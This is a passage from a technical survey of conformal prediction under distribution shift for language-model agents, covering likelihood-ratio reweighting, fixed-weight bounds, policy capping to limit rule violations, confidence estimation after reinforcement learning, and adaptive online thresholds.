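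In practice, the developer doesn't know the new proportions, but can estimate the ratios from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. With 1,000 of each, the example has 800 hard requests, of which 600 are new, so the classifier gives a hard request a 75% chance of being new. The odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which is the correct weight. For easy requests, 400 of 1,200 are new, so the odds are 0.5.

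Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs such as air speed and wing angle. They created a shift by drawing test cases unevenly and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more between splits with weights. It varied almost as much when they ran the unweighted method without a shift on a calibration set cut down to the effective sample size, which suggests that the smaller effective sample size explains most of the extra variation.

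These were favourable conditions. There were only five inputs, and logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, can exactly represent the formula that generated the shift. All the cases also came from the same data, so the relation between inputs and noise could not have changed.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

It is hardest to check whether the relation between requests and correct tools has changed. Suppose the same requests arrive in two cases, 40% easy and 60% hard. In the first case, nothing else is different, and the weighted threshold restores 90% coverage. In the second, a supplier has moved some functions to a different tool, so one in five hard requests now needs a tool to which the model gives almost no probability. The sets miss the right tool for those requests, and coverage of hard requests drops from 85% to 0.8 × 85% = 68%. Overall coverage is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 68%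 = 80%, the same as before the correction.

Because the inputs are identical in the two worlds, so are the weights, the threshold and the sets. Collecting more unlabelled requests would not help, since those would be identical too. Any method that guaranteed 90% coverage in both worlds, and in every other world with the same inputs, would have to include almost every tool in its sets, which would make them useless. Checking the sets against 100 new requests with known answers would usually reveal the difference, because they would miss about 10 in the stable world and about 20 in the altered one.

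Whether the assumption holds also depends on what the developer counts as an input. If the weights use only the length of a request, and requests of every length become harder on average, the assumption fails even though no tool has changed. Leaving out inputs is safe when the developer knows what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if one variable, such as the customer's country, accounts for the whole change, so that requests from each country look as they did before, the ratio for that variable alone gives the correct weights.

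The method also requires that the new distribution not depend on the calibration data, as Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. An agent that learns from past runs which tasks to attempt violates this requirement, although it may then be possible to compute the ratios directly from the agent's policy.

### Too few old cases of the right kind

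If the calibration set contained no hard requests, the ratio for them would be infinite, and no weighting of easy requests could make up for the gap. With only five hard requests among 1,000, each would have a weight of 0.6 / 0.005 = 120, and a new hard request would hold 120 / 1,120 = 10.7% of the total weight. The calibration cases would then hold less than the required 90%, so the prediction set would contain every tool. Such a set is valid but useless, except as a sign to the developer that the calibration data include too few similar requests.

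Estimated ratios can hide this problem. In the wing-noise experiment, one of the classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implied an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the weights finite by limiting its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the estimated odds at 99, even where the old data contain no comparable inputs.

Text makes these difficulties much worse. A classifier can often separate old requests from new ones by a date, a product name or a change in a form's wording. The old requests then get weights near zero, even if that detail doesn't affect how hard the task is. Small differences also compound. If a yes-or-no feature goes from 50% to 60% of requests, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04, so little information is lost. With 100 independent features like this, the average squared weight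 is 1.04 to the hundredth power, or about 50, and the calibration set is only about as informative as an unweighted set one-fiftieth its size.

### Choosing the weights in advance

A developer can avoid estimating ratios by fixing the weights beforehand, for example by giving each case 99% of the weight of the next more recent one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove how much coverage this can lose. Let the new case have weight 1, the old ones weights between 0 and 1, and let v_i be old case i's share of the total. Then

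coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ v_i d_i,

where α is the accepted miss rate and d_i measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when case i and the new case swap places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between case i's distribution and the new case's.

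Suppose cases from before a software update hold 20% of the weight and are at a distance of 0.1 from the new case, while later cases don't differ from it. Coverage then falls by at most 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 4 percentage points, so a 90% target gives at least 86%. If the older cases are useless for predicting the new one, weights that shrink by 1% per case limit the loss to 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases since the update. That is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. Faster shrinkage would reduce the influence of the older cases sooner but also lower the effective sample size, which never exceeds 199 even at 1% per case, however long the record.

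Barber and colleagues used these weights to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Weighting raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and made the prediction intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, coverage was 90.8% with weights and 89.9% without. Unlike estimated likelihood ratios, fixed weights keep the full coverage guarantee when there is no shift.

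A developer rarely knows how large the loss term in the bound is. The distances are measured on the scores, and computing the scores of new cases requires right answers that nobody has yet. Distances between inputs are no substitute. Two sets of requests can be worded so differently that their distance is close to 1 and still produce the same scores, while identical requests can produce different scores, as in the two worlds above. The developer may not even know whether coverage will fall, because it rises above the target if the new cases are easier to predict. A developer with enough labelled new cases to estimate the distances could calibrate on those cases instead.

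Barber and colleagues reply that choosing sensible weights takes only a rough idea of how conditions change, such as slow drift. That is a fair defence, but a rough idea doesn't give anyone a number to write into a service agreement. Their result also applies directly only to weights fixed in advance. Weights that depend on the current case, such as ToolChain-CRC's similarity weights, need a more complicated version of the bound.

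### Estimating ratios from the meaning of prompts

Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP), by Lin, Li and colleagues, goes back to estimating ratios but first simplifies the inputs. An embedding model converts each prompt into 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier then learns to distinguish the old prompts from an unlabelled batch of new ones, and DS-CP uses the classifier's odds to set the weights.

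Even with 384 numbers, a new prompt can have a far larger weight than any calibration case, and its set would then include every option. DS-CP therefore replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration case. The threshold no longer depends on the individual prompt, so the developer computes it once for the whole batch. This gives up the exact guarantee, and the developer is no longer alerted by a set that contains every option. Lin, Li and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as the one for fixed weights, with a loss that is just as hard to measure.

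They tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs were below the target. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

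The gains were largest where coverage had been worst, which Lin, Li and colleagues take as evidence that DS-CP responds to the shift and doesn't just enlarge all sets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because loosening every threshold by the same amount would also help most where coverage is low, since coverage near 100% has little room to rise. They compared DS-CP mainly with ordinary conformal prediction, so we can't easily tell how much of the gain comes from the weights. Comparing it with uniformly looser thresholds that produce sets of the same average size would settle the question.

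### New mixtures of known domains

The problem is easier if the new requests are a mixture of domains that the calibration set already contains, and only the proportions are unknown. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an input belongs to each domain. Their threshold is the smallest score q for which

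Σ λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where λ_k is the estimated probability of domain k, n_k is its number of calibration cases, and m_k(q) is how many of those score at most q. The developer can use the probabilities for each input separately or average them over a batch. If the classifier is certain about every input, using them separately amounts to having one threshold per domain.

For the batch version, the guarantee requires the classifier's average probabilities to match the true proportions in every mixture that might occur. An exact match is very demanding, although Wang and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy because well-trained models tend to come close. If a mixture contains only one domain, the classifier must recognize every input from that domain with certainty. That is plausible for telling trivia from mathematics, but less so for telling easy and hard versions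 of the same task apart. If a classifier assigns 10% of hard requests to the easy group, a stream of only hard requests will appear to be 10% easy, and the prediction sets will be too small.

In tests with images from 26 domains, both versions maintained 95% coverage across 100 random mixtures. The unweighted threshold fell short in some mixtures, and a threshold suited to the hardest domain gave far more coverage than needed. When the domains of the calibration cases were unknown, Wang and colleagues used only the 10% of cases most similar to each new input and gave the closest ones the most weight. This method does not guarantee coverage, but it reached the target in most mixtures.

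They also applied the similarity weights to detecting false answers by the language model Llama-3-8B on varying mixtures of trivia questions and school mathematics. On average, the share of false answers detected was close to the target with or without the weights, but it varied less from mixture to mixture when the weights were used. None of these versions can compensate for a new domain that is missing from the calibration set.

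### Following prompts that keep changing

Long answers need a different kind of guarantee because there is no short list of options from which to form a set. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, divide an answer into separate claims, score each one, and delete those that score below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that factuality, the percentage of shortened answers that contain no false claim, is at least 90%, for example.

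The guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports such a failure when the calibration claims came from GPT-4 but the answers came from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand the change, but they could keep far fewer claims.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a continually changing stream of prompts for which no correct answers are supplied. Its method updates several estimates of the likelihood ratio with each new prompt. One estimate restarts at every step, another every two steps, and others every four, eight and so on, so some follow recent prompts while others use a longer history. The method combines the estimates, giving more influence to those that have performed better, and uses the result in the weighted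 threshold.

Hu and colleagues simulated 2,000-step shifts in answers to medical questions (MedLFQA) and in short biographies (WikiData). The table shows their results for a gradual shift, with a factuality target of 90%. The "preselected shifts" method comes from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). It avoids estimating ratios by guaranteeing the result for every reweighting in a class that the developer chooses in advance. The "fixed classifier" method estimates the ratios once, from all the test prompts, which a live system would not have.

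| Method | MedLFQA: factuality | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: factuality | WikiData: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Preselected shifts | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Fixed classifier | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact came close to the target on both datasets. On the biographies, the fixed classifier did equally well and kept slightly more claims, and even the ordinary method was less than two points short. CoFact did better on the medical questions, but its ability to follow changes can't fully explain why. Even when the shift was constant, the fixed classifier reached only 85.9%, while CoFact reached 90.4% and deleted about twice as many claims. The two methods estimate ratios differently, and CoFact's estimates may lead to more cautious thresholds.

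In these simulations, Hu and colleagues drew all test prompts from the same pool as the calibration prompts, so the relation between a prompt and the truth of the answer stayed the same by design. They also ran a more realistic test on 1,450 prompts from real users, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. CoFact was below the target for the first 50 steps and close to it after step 150, while the ordinary method stayed below it.

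CoFact's theoretical guarantee limits the average error over many prompts but allows bad stretches such as those first 50 steps. The average error approaches the target as the numbers of prompts and calibration cases grow, provided that the total amount of change grows more slowly than the number of prompts. The proof also assumes that the true ratios follow a particular formula and that the relation between prompts and outcomes never changes. A developer can't confirm that last assumption from the prompts alone, no matter how many there are.

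### When the right answers change in frequency

Sometimes a change in how often each answer is right describes a shift more naturally than a change in the inputs. Suppose the refund tool used to be right for 10% of requests and is now right for 30%, but requests that need it look the same as before. The weight of each old case then depends on its right answer. Refund cases get 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and all others get 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version of weighted conformal prediction to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). Since the right tool for a new request is unknown, the software tests each option. To test the refund tool, it gives the new request a weight of 3, computes the threshold and keeps the tool if its score is no higher than the threshold.

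The developer can estimate the new frequencies without labels by counting the model's predictions and correcting for its known error rates. If the model predicts "refund" for 90% of refund requests and 5% of others, and it now predicts "refund" for 30.5% of all requests, the true share of refund requests is 30%, because 0.9 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%. This works only if those error rates still hold, and a change in a tool or in the agent can alter them along with the frequencies.

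## Correcting for changes in the agent's own behaviour

When retraining or new instructions change an agent's policy, the old calibration data no longer match the situations the agent encounters. But the developer has both versions of the agent, so they can often calculate how much more likely the new one is to take a given action instead of estimating this from samples.

### When past data decide which cases come next

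The weighted threshold of Tibshirani and colleagues loses its guarantee when an agent uses its past cases to choose the next ones. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Under this shift, a model's training data also determine which inputs it receives next, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

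In the main example, a laboratory measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a protein that should be brighter. Such a model tends to propose proteins whose brightness it overestimates, so its errors on the measured proteins are a poor guide to its error on the new one.

To weight an old case, software retrains the model on data that leave out that case and include the new one with a guessed outcome. The weight is the probability that the retrained model would propose the old case, divided by that case's probability in the original data. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the prediction sets then have the stated coverage for any kind of model, if the laboratory knows both probabilities. The sets tend to grow as the proposals move away from the training data.

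Software has to repeat the calculation for every old case and every possible outcome. One of the experiments had 96 measured proteins and 111 possible brightness values, which would mean training 97 × 111 models, or nearly 10,800. A shortcut for simple linear models reduces the number to 97, but few developers could retrain a language model even that often.

The easier solution is to train on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest. The calibration cases then don't influence the model, so ordinary likelihood-ratio weights are valid again. This is enough for a single round, but if the agent keeps learning from its results, each round's cases depend on earlier rounds, and the developer needs a more general correction.

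### Any distribution, for a price

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* provides a general formula for weighting cases. The weights depend on the probability of each order in which the cases, old and new, could have arrived. A case's weight is the total probability of the orders in which it comes last, divided by the total for all orders. Under exchangeability, all orders are equally probable, so every case gets the same weight. With the general weights, conformal prediction keeps its guarantee for any joint distribution that has a probability density, however strongly the cases depend on one another.

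Twenty old cases and one new one have 21! (about 5 × 10^19) possible orders. The developer must also know the probability of each order, but people use conformal prediction largely because they don't know such probabilities.

The calculation becomes feasible when the agent picks each new input based on all the data so far and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. The unknown outcome probabilities are then the same in every ordering, so they cancel and leave only the agent's own selection probabilities. With 32 initial cases and five rounds, the exact weights still involve about 52 million orderings. Counting only the last two rounds reduces this to 1,332, but the weights become approximate and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

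In a test over ten rounds of protein design with a neural network, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target in every round when its weights were based on the last three or four rounds. Ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell below the target. But some of the intervals were infinitely wide because the model had moved too far from its old data. In a further experiment, limiting how strongly the model could favour certain inputs made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

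### Capping the new policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only such limits, without prediction sets. It restricts the agent's behaviour until the expected rate of violations of a given rule is acceptable.

Suppose the old agent takes a risky action in 10% of cases. That action breaks a rule 10% of the time, and all other actions do so 1% of the time, so the overall violation rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. A new version takes the risky action in 50% of cases, which raises the rate to 5.5%. The developer can calculate the new rate from the old agent's records alone by giving each risky action a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and every other action a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. If the developer accepts a violation rate of at most 4%, the agent may take the risky action in at most a third of cases.

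To get there, the method caps the ratio between the policies. In situation x, the capped agent takes action a with a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x)),

where π_new and π_safe are the two policies and β is the cap. A very low cap reproduces the safe policy and a very high one the new policy. In the example, a cap of 2.5 gives the risky action its share of one third.

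The agent can follow the capped policy through rejection sampling. The new policy proposes an action, and software accepts it with probability β × π_safe / π_new, or always if that value is above 1. In this example, it accepts half of the risky proposals (2.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.5) and all the others. After a rejection, the new policy proposes again.

In practice the developer doesn't know the true violation rates and has to estimate them. Some estimates will be too low by chance. If the developer estimates the risk of many candidate policies and releases the boldest one that looks safe, they will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Prinster and colleagues therefore choose the cap as follows.

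1. Record the safe policy's actions and whether each one broke the rule.
2. Start with a cap so low that the capped policy is practically the safe one.
3. Reweight the recorded actions to match the capped policy and compute the violation rate. Include one imaginary further action, with the largest possible weight, and count it as a violation.
4. Raise the cap and repeat until the rate exceeds the limit. Use the last cap that passed.

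If 1,000 recorded actions matched the true rates exactly, the imaginary violation would lower the permitted share of risky actions from 33% to about 30%.

The theorem says that the expected violation rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where α is the limit and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when a different case replaces one of the recorded ones. With a 4% limit and an ε of 1%, the bound is about 5%. With an ε of 10% it is 13.6%, so a cap that depends heavily on a few records offers little protection. The result also requires exact weights. After several updates these are too expensive to compute, and the experiments treat all past actions as draws from a mixture of the earlier policies.

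The experiment on medical questions, one of the three main ones, tested a related method for choosing thresholds and involved no change of policy. The method removed doubtful claims from answers to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a target. Over 25 random splits of the data and targets from 0.5% to 10%, it met the target and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

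In the second experiment, a model chose which records to learn from next, starting with 48 and adding ten. The researchers had marked some records as off limits and allowed the model to pick them in 20% of its choices. On all three datasets the violation rate stayed at that limit while the model's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without the limit.

The third experiment had a small language model propose sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. The cap kept violations under control, and with violation limits above 60%, the search did slightly better than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A limit that lets 60% of proposals fail may suit a laboratory screening candidates, but it is unlikely to suit an agent that issues refunds. None of the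 experiments tested an agent making a long series of tool calls.

### What the cap takes for granted

The method needs the probability of each action under both policies, which isn't available for some commercial models. Even with an open model, an agent that reasons in writing can arrive at the same action through too many different texts for their probabilities to be added up. Comparing the probabilities of the complete texts avoids the sum, but the ratio may then be extreme just because the new version words its reasoning differently. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios where they can't be computed, which brings back the difficulties of estimating likelihood ratios for text.

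The situations and the consequences of actions must also stay the same. If the airline changes its seat rule in the week of the update, the old records give the wrong risk for both versions of the agent. The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, so the capped agent may break rules far more often with one group of customers than with another.

Finally, the safe policy must actually be safe, and its records must be accurate. If reviewers had missed half of the violations caused by the risky action in the example, the new policy's estimated rate would be 3%. The method would then release the policy without a cap, even though its true rate would be 5.5%. Actions that the safe policy never takes are less dangerous, because any multiple of zero is zero, so the cap rules them out. However, this also means the agent can't use the method to learn a wholly new action.

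### Small changes over many steps

Policy control is simplest for single decisions. Over a whole run, each action affects the next situation, so the developer has to compare the probabilities of the entire run under the old and new policies. If the tools respond as they did before, the probabilities of their responses cancel, and the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios at its steps.

Such products grow quickly. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 50 steps, the run's ratio is 1.2^50, or about 9,100. If 999 other runs each had a ratio of 1, this run would have 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size would be about 1.2, so the estimated failure rate would depend almost entirely on how that one run ended.

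The records usually contain no run with a ratio of 9,100 or more. Ratios average 1 under the old policy, so at most one in 9,100 of its runs can have a ratio that high. The estimate then omits runs that the new agent may produce often, and it can look reassuringly stable because the records contain no heavily weighted run to shift it.

With bigger changes in behaviour, the old runs become uninformative after far fewer steps. Suppose the old agent chose equally between two actions at every step and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time. After ten steps, 1,000 old runs provide about as much information as seven runs of the new agent.

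Capping each step's ratio doesn't solve this, because the capped ratios still multiply. To keep the ratio for a 50-step run at or below 2.5, the developer would have to hold every step's ratio to about 1.018. An action the old agent took 10% of the time could then rise to only 10.2%. Capping the ratio of the whole run would leave the agent more freedom, but software would have to reject some runs after they had finished. This is possible in a simulation, but outside one the agent may already have paid out a refund by then.

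For long tasks, the developer will usually do better to run the new version on a sample of tasks under supervision and calibrate on those runs. Old runs remain useful when an update affects only one or two decisions per run.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Weighting old runs can correct for how often the agent takes each action, but it can't fix a confidence estimate based on the agent's reasoning or internal activations if training has changed what those signals mean. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* measured this problem in a small question-answering agent that uses a search tool. It took six ways of estimating confidence from the original agent and applied them to a version that reinforcement learning had changed.

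| Evidence behind the estimate | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate layers' predictions, random forest | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| Token probabilities during the run (HTC) | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| Activations' response to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| Intermediate layers' predictions, logistic regression | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| Agreement with an earlier version of the model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
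| Whether the agent has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

The four estimators that performed best before training declined the most, and one of them ended up no better than chance. A developer who had picked the best estimator for the old agent would have ended up with one of the worst for the new agent.

To find the cause, the researchers tested the three estimators that read internal activations. They gave both versions of the agent the same search results and kept only questions that both answered identically. A gap remained. Replacing the new agent's reasoning with the old agent's closed 11% to 52% of it, so changed reasoning is part of the cause. Changes inside the model probably account for some of the rest, since replaying old text doesn't undo them.

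Agreement between repeated answers was less affected by training. The researchers stopped each run just before the final answer and had the model answer five times. Combined measures of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, both before and after training.

Their own method trains a scorer on labelled runs of the old agent, with agreement as one of its inputs. It then adjusts the scores on unlabelled runs of the new agent so that runs with more agreement tend to rank higher. The method's AUROC averaged 0.721 over four datasets, compared with about 0.65 for the best alternatives. Most of that advantage comes from the scorer, which reached 0.704 without the adjustment. The adjustment made the average ECE slightly worse, raising it from 0.065 to 0.069.

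However, if reinforcement learning makes the agent give the same wrong answer more consistently, this method will raise the agent's confidence in that answer. The tests covered models with three to seven billion parameters answering factual questions, so they provide little evidence about larger agents on long tasks.

An agent's scores can also change without retraining. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) shows that coverage calibrated on a model answering alone can fail once the model reads other agents' answers, because those answers change the model's scores for the same question.

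### When predictions change what people do

People may respond to an agent's decisions too. If a bank's agent grants loans to people above a certain credit score, applicants will try to raise their scores, and the loan itself changes a borrower's chance of default. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, which changes the decisions again. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study coverage at the point where retraining no longer changes the model.

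They measure the strength of the response with a number L. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions of cases they produce differ by at most L × d in total variation. In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the greatest concentration of applicants around any one score. Moving the cutoff slightly has a larger effect when many applicants are close to it.

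When L is below 1, retraining passes on at most a fraction L of an earlier error to the next round. These fractions add up to 1 + L + L² + … = 1 / (1 − L), so an error can double at L = 0.5 and grow tenfold at L = 0.9. Halving a statistical error takes about four times as much data, so the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − L)², which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

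When L is 1 or more, no procedure with limited data can guarantee both the stated coverage and informative prediction sets in every environment of that kind. This is a worst-case result, so a particular bank might still do well. The bank would have trouble telling which case it is in, because L is hard to measure and depends on how one defines the distance between two models.

A bank doesn't need to reach the settling point exactly. If its model is within distance e of that point, and the bank calibrates on new cases collected after freezing the model, coverage at the settling point is at least 1 − α − L × e. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.04, coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most two percentage points.

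Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated applicants who manipulate their details, using a public set of credit records. When they calibrated on the old records, coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation increased. Repeatedly retraining the model and calibrating on fresh cases kept coverage close to 90%, but the prediction intervals became much wider.

The proof relies on a simpler fact that holds for any L. If the bank stops changing its model and then collects calibration cases, split conformal prediction has its usual guarantee for as long as applicants keep responding in the same way. But if the bank uses the new prediction sets to decide who gets a loan, applicants may respond to that too, which would make the calibration cases out of date again.

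## Adjusting thresholds as outcomes come in

A developer can use the outcome of each prediction to correct the threshold while the agent works, instead of recalibrating from scratch after every change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed the basic method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which makes prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit. ACI's guarantee doesn't require exchangeability and holds for any sequence of cases, including the dependent steps of a single run. But it bounds only the average error over many outcomes, so the error rate can still be high for parts of a run.

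### One miss against nine hits

In split conformal prediction, the threshold for a 10% miss rate is roughly the 90th percentile of past scores. ACI keeps the target α at 10% but computes the percentile from a working level α_t, which changes after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss takes the level from 10% to 5.5%, so the next threshold is the 94.5th percentile of past scores. Nine hits then bring the level back to 10%. If more than one set in ten misses, the level keeps falling and the sets keep growing.

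The proof depends on the level being unable to run away. When it falls below 0, ACI returns a set with every option, which can't miss, so the level rises again. When it climbs above 1, ACI returns an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T outcomes, the level changes by γ × (αT − number of misses) in total, and because that change is limited, the number of misses can't stray far from αT. Dividing by γT gives

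|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT),

where α_1 is the starting level. Starting from 0.10, this is 19/T, or 0.019 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.38 after 50. For a single 50-step run, the bound allows anything from no misses to 24, so a developer learns almost nothing from it.

The same proof limits the number of misses more tightly when the level starts low. A level that starts at 0.10 can fall by at most 0.15, which allows three misses more than the target, or at most eight in a 50-step run. But ACI stays within this limit by making its sets larger. Three misses in a row lower the level to −0.035, and the next seven sets then contain every tool, though one of those misses may already have ruined the run.

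Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on data with known shifts, including county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered about 3,000 counties from east to west, roughly as results arrive on election night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the counts moved to a new time zone. ACI kept coverage near the 90% target, with fluctuations about as large as chance alone would produce.

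### Choosing the step size

A small step keeps the sets stable but is slow to react to a shift. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. With that value the bound becomes 181/T, which takes about 9,500 outcomes to fall to 0.019. A large step reacts quickly but makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

The ideal level is the one that would give exactly 10% misses at a given moment, and the best step size depends on how fast that level moves. Under a simplified model of changing conditions, Gibbs and Candès derive a step size of √(2m), where m is the ideal level's average movement per case, which developers don't usually know. If m is 0.0002, the step should be 0.02. Even with that step size, their bound allows the true miss rate to be about 14 percentage points from the target in a typical case, assuming the miss rate changes one for one with the level.

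Running several step sizes at once removes the need to choose one in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run parallel copies of ACI with different step sizes and pick one at random for each prediction, favoring those that have done best recently. A similar method by Zaffran and colleagues weights old and new results equally, so it can be slow to switch to a larger step when a long period of gradual drift ends in a sudden change.

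Strongly adaptive methods aim to do well over every stretch of a sequence, whether short or long. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, start a new threshold tracker at every step and give each one a limited lifetime. Some trackers therefore use only the latest outcomes while others use a longer history, and the method gives more weight to those that have done well. They tested the method on 4,227 daily time series with a 90% coverage target. With one of the forecasting models they tried, ordinary conformal prediction covered 76.9% of the values, while their method covered 86.9% with narrower intervals. In the worst stretch of 20 predictions, the average gap between the error rate and its target fell from 47 percentage points to 21.

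Another approach borrows from the controllers that hold a temperature or a speed steady. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) move the threshold itself after each outcome and add a correction based on the running total of errors. They also train a second model to predict the next score, so that the threshold can change before any misses occur. They applied this to four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with an 80% target. During ten weeks of winter 2020–21, the original intervals missed eight times and the corrected ones three times. The second model had learned from errors in other states, where the winter wave came at about the same time. Similarly, a company with many agents that use the same booking system could use one agent's failures to correct the thresholds of the others.

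Moving the threshold directly also avoids the infinitely wide intervals that ACI can return after several misses. This advantage matters less for an agent that chooses from a short list of tools, because a high enough threshold still puts every tool in the prediction set.

A constant step has a drawback when conditions are stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with a constant step, true coverage falls to 0% and rises to 100% infinitely often, even if the cases are independent and conditions never change. These extremes may be very rare when the step is small. If the step shrinks at a suitable rate, such as t^−0.6 after t outcomes, the threshold settles at the right value in stable conditions, and the long-run guarantee still holds for any sequence.

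However, the guarantee then takes effect more slowly. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound after 1,000 outcomes is 0.13 for this shrinking step, compared with 0.02 for a constant step of 0.05. The step has also fallen to 0.016 by then, so the threshold will adjust slowly if a tool changes. The developer can reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift. The average error still approaches the target as long as resets are rare and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them.

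### Meeting the target with useless sets

A method can reach its long-run coverage target with useless prediction sets. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest way, which is to return every option in 90% of cases and none in the rest. An agent with twenty tools would get the full list nine times out of ten and an empty list otherwise. Coverage would be 90% whatever the requests were, without any use of the model's scores.

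ACI does almost the same if the step is far too large. Suppose the step size is 10, the target is 10% and the level starts at 0.10. If the first set hits, the level jumps to 1.1 and the second set is empty. That miss lowers the level to −7.9, so the next eight sets contain every tool, after which the level is back at 0.10. Only one set in ten depends on the model's scores. Yet the bound after 1,000 outcomes is 0.001, compared with 0.019 for a step size of 0.05, so a developer who chose between the two by this bound would pick the worse one.

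Bastani and colleagues also raised a subtler objection. Even with an ordinary step size, the working level may swing between far too low and far too high, so that coverage is right only because the errors cancel. Gibbs and Candès called this objection natural in 2022, but report that their version with several step sizes did not show this behavior in experiments.

One remedy is to require the right coverage separately for each threshold that the method uses. Returning full and empty sets then fails, because the threshold behind the full sets has 100% coverage and the one behind the empty sets has 0%. The method by Bastani and colleagues guarantees this kind of coverage within any groups that the developer names in advance, such as refunds or requests from new customers, even if the groups overlap. The coverage gap for each combination of group and threshold range shrinks roughly in proportion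 to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that combination has occurred, so small gaps take a lot of data. With five separate groups and ten threshold ranges, 1,000 outcomes leave an average of 20 per combination, for which 1/√n is still about 0.22.

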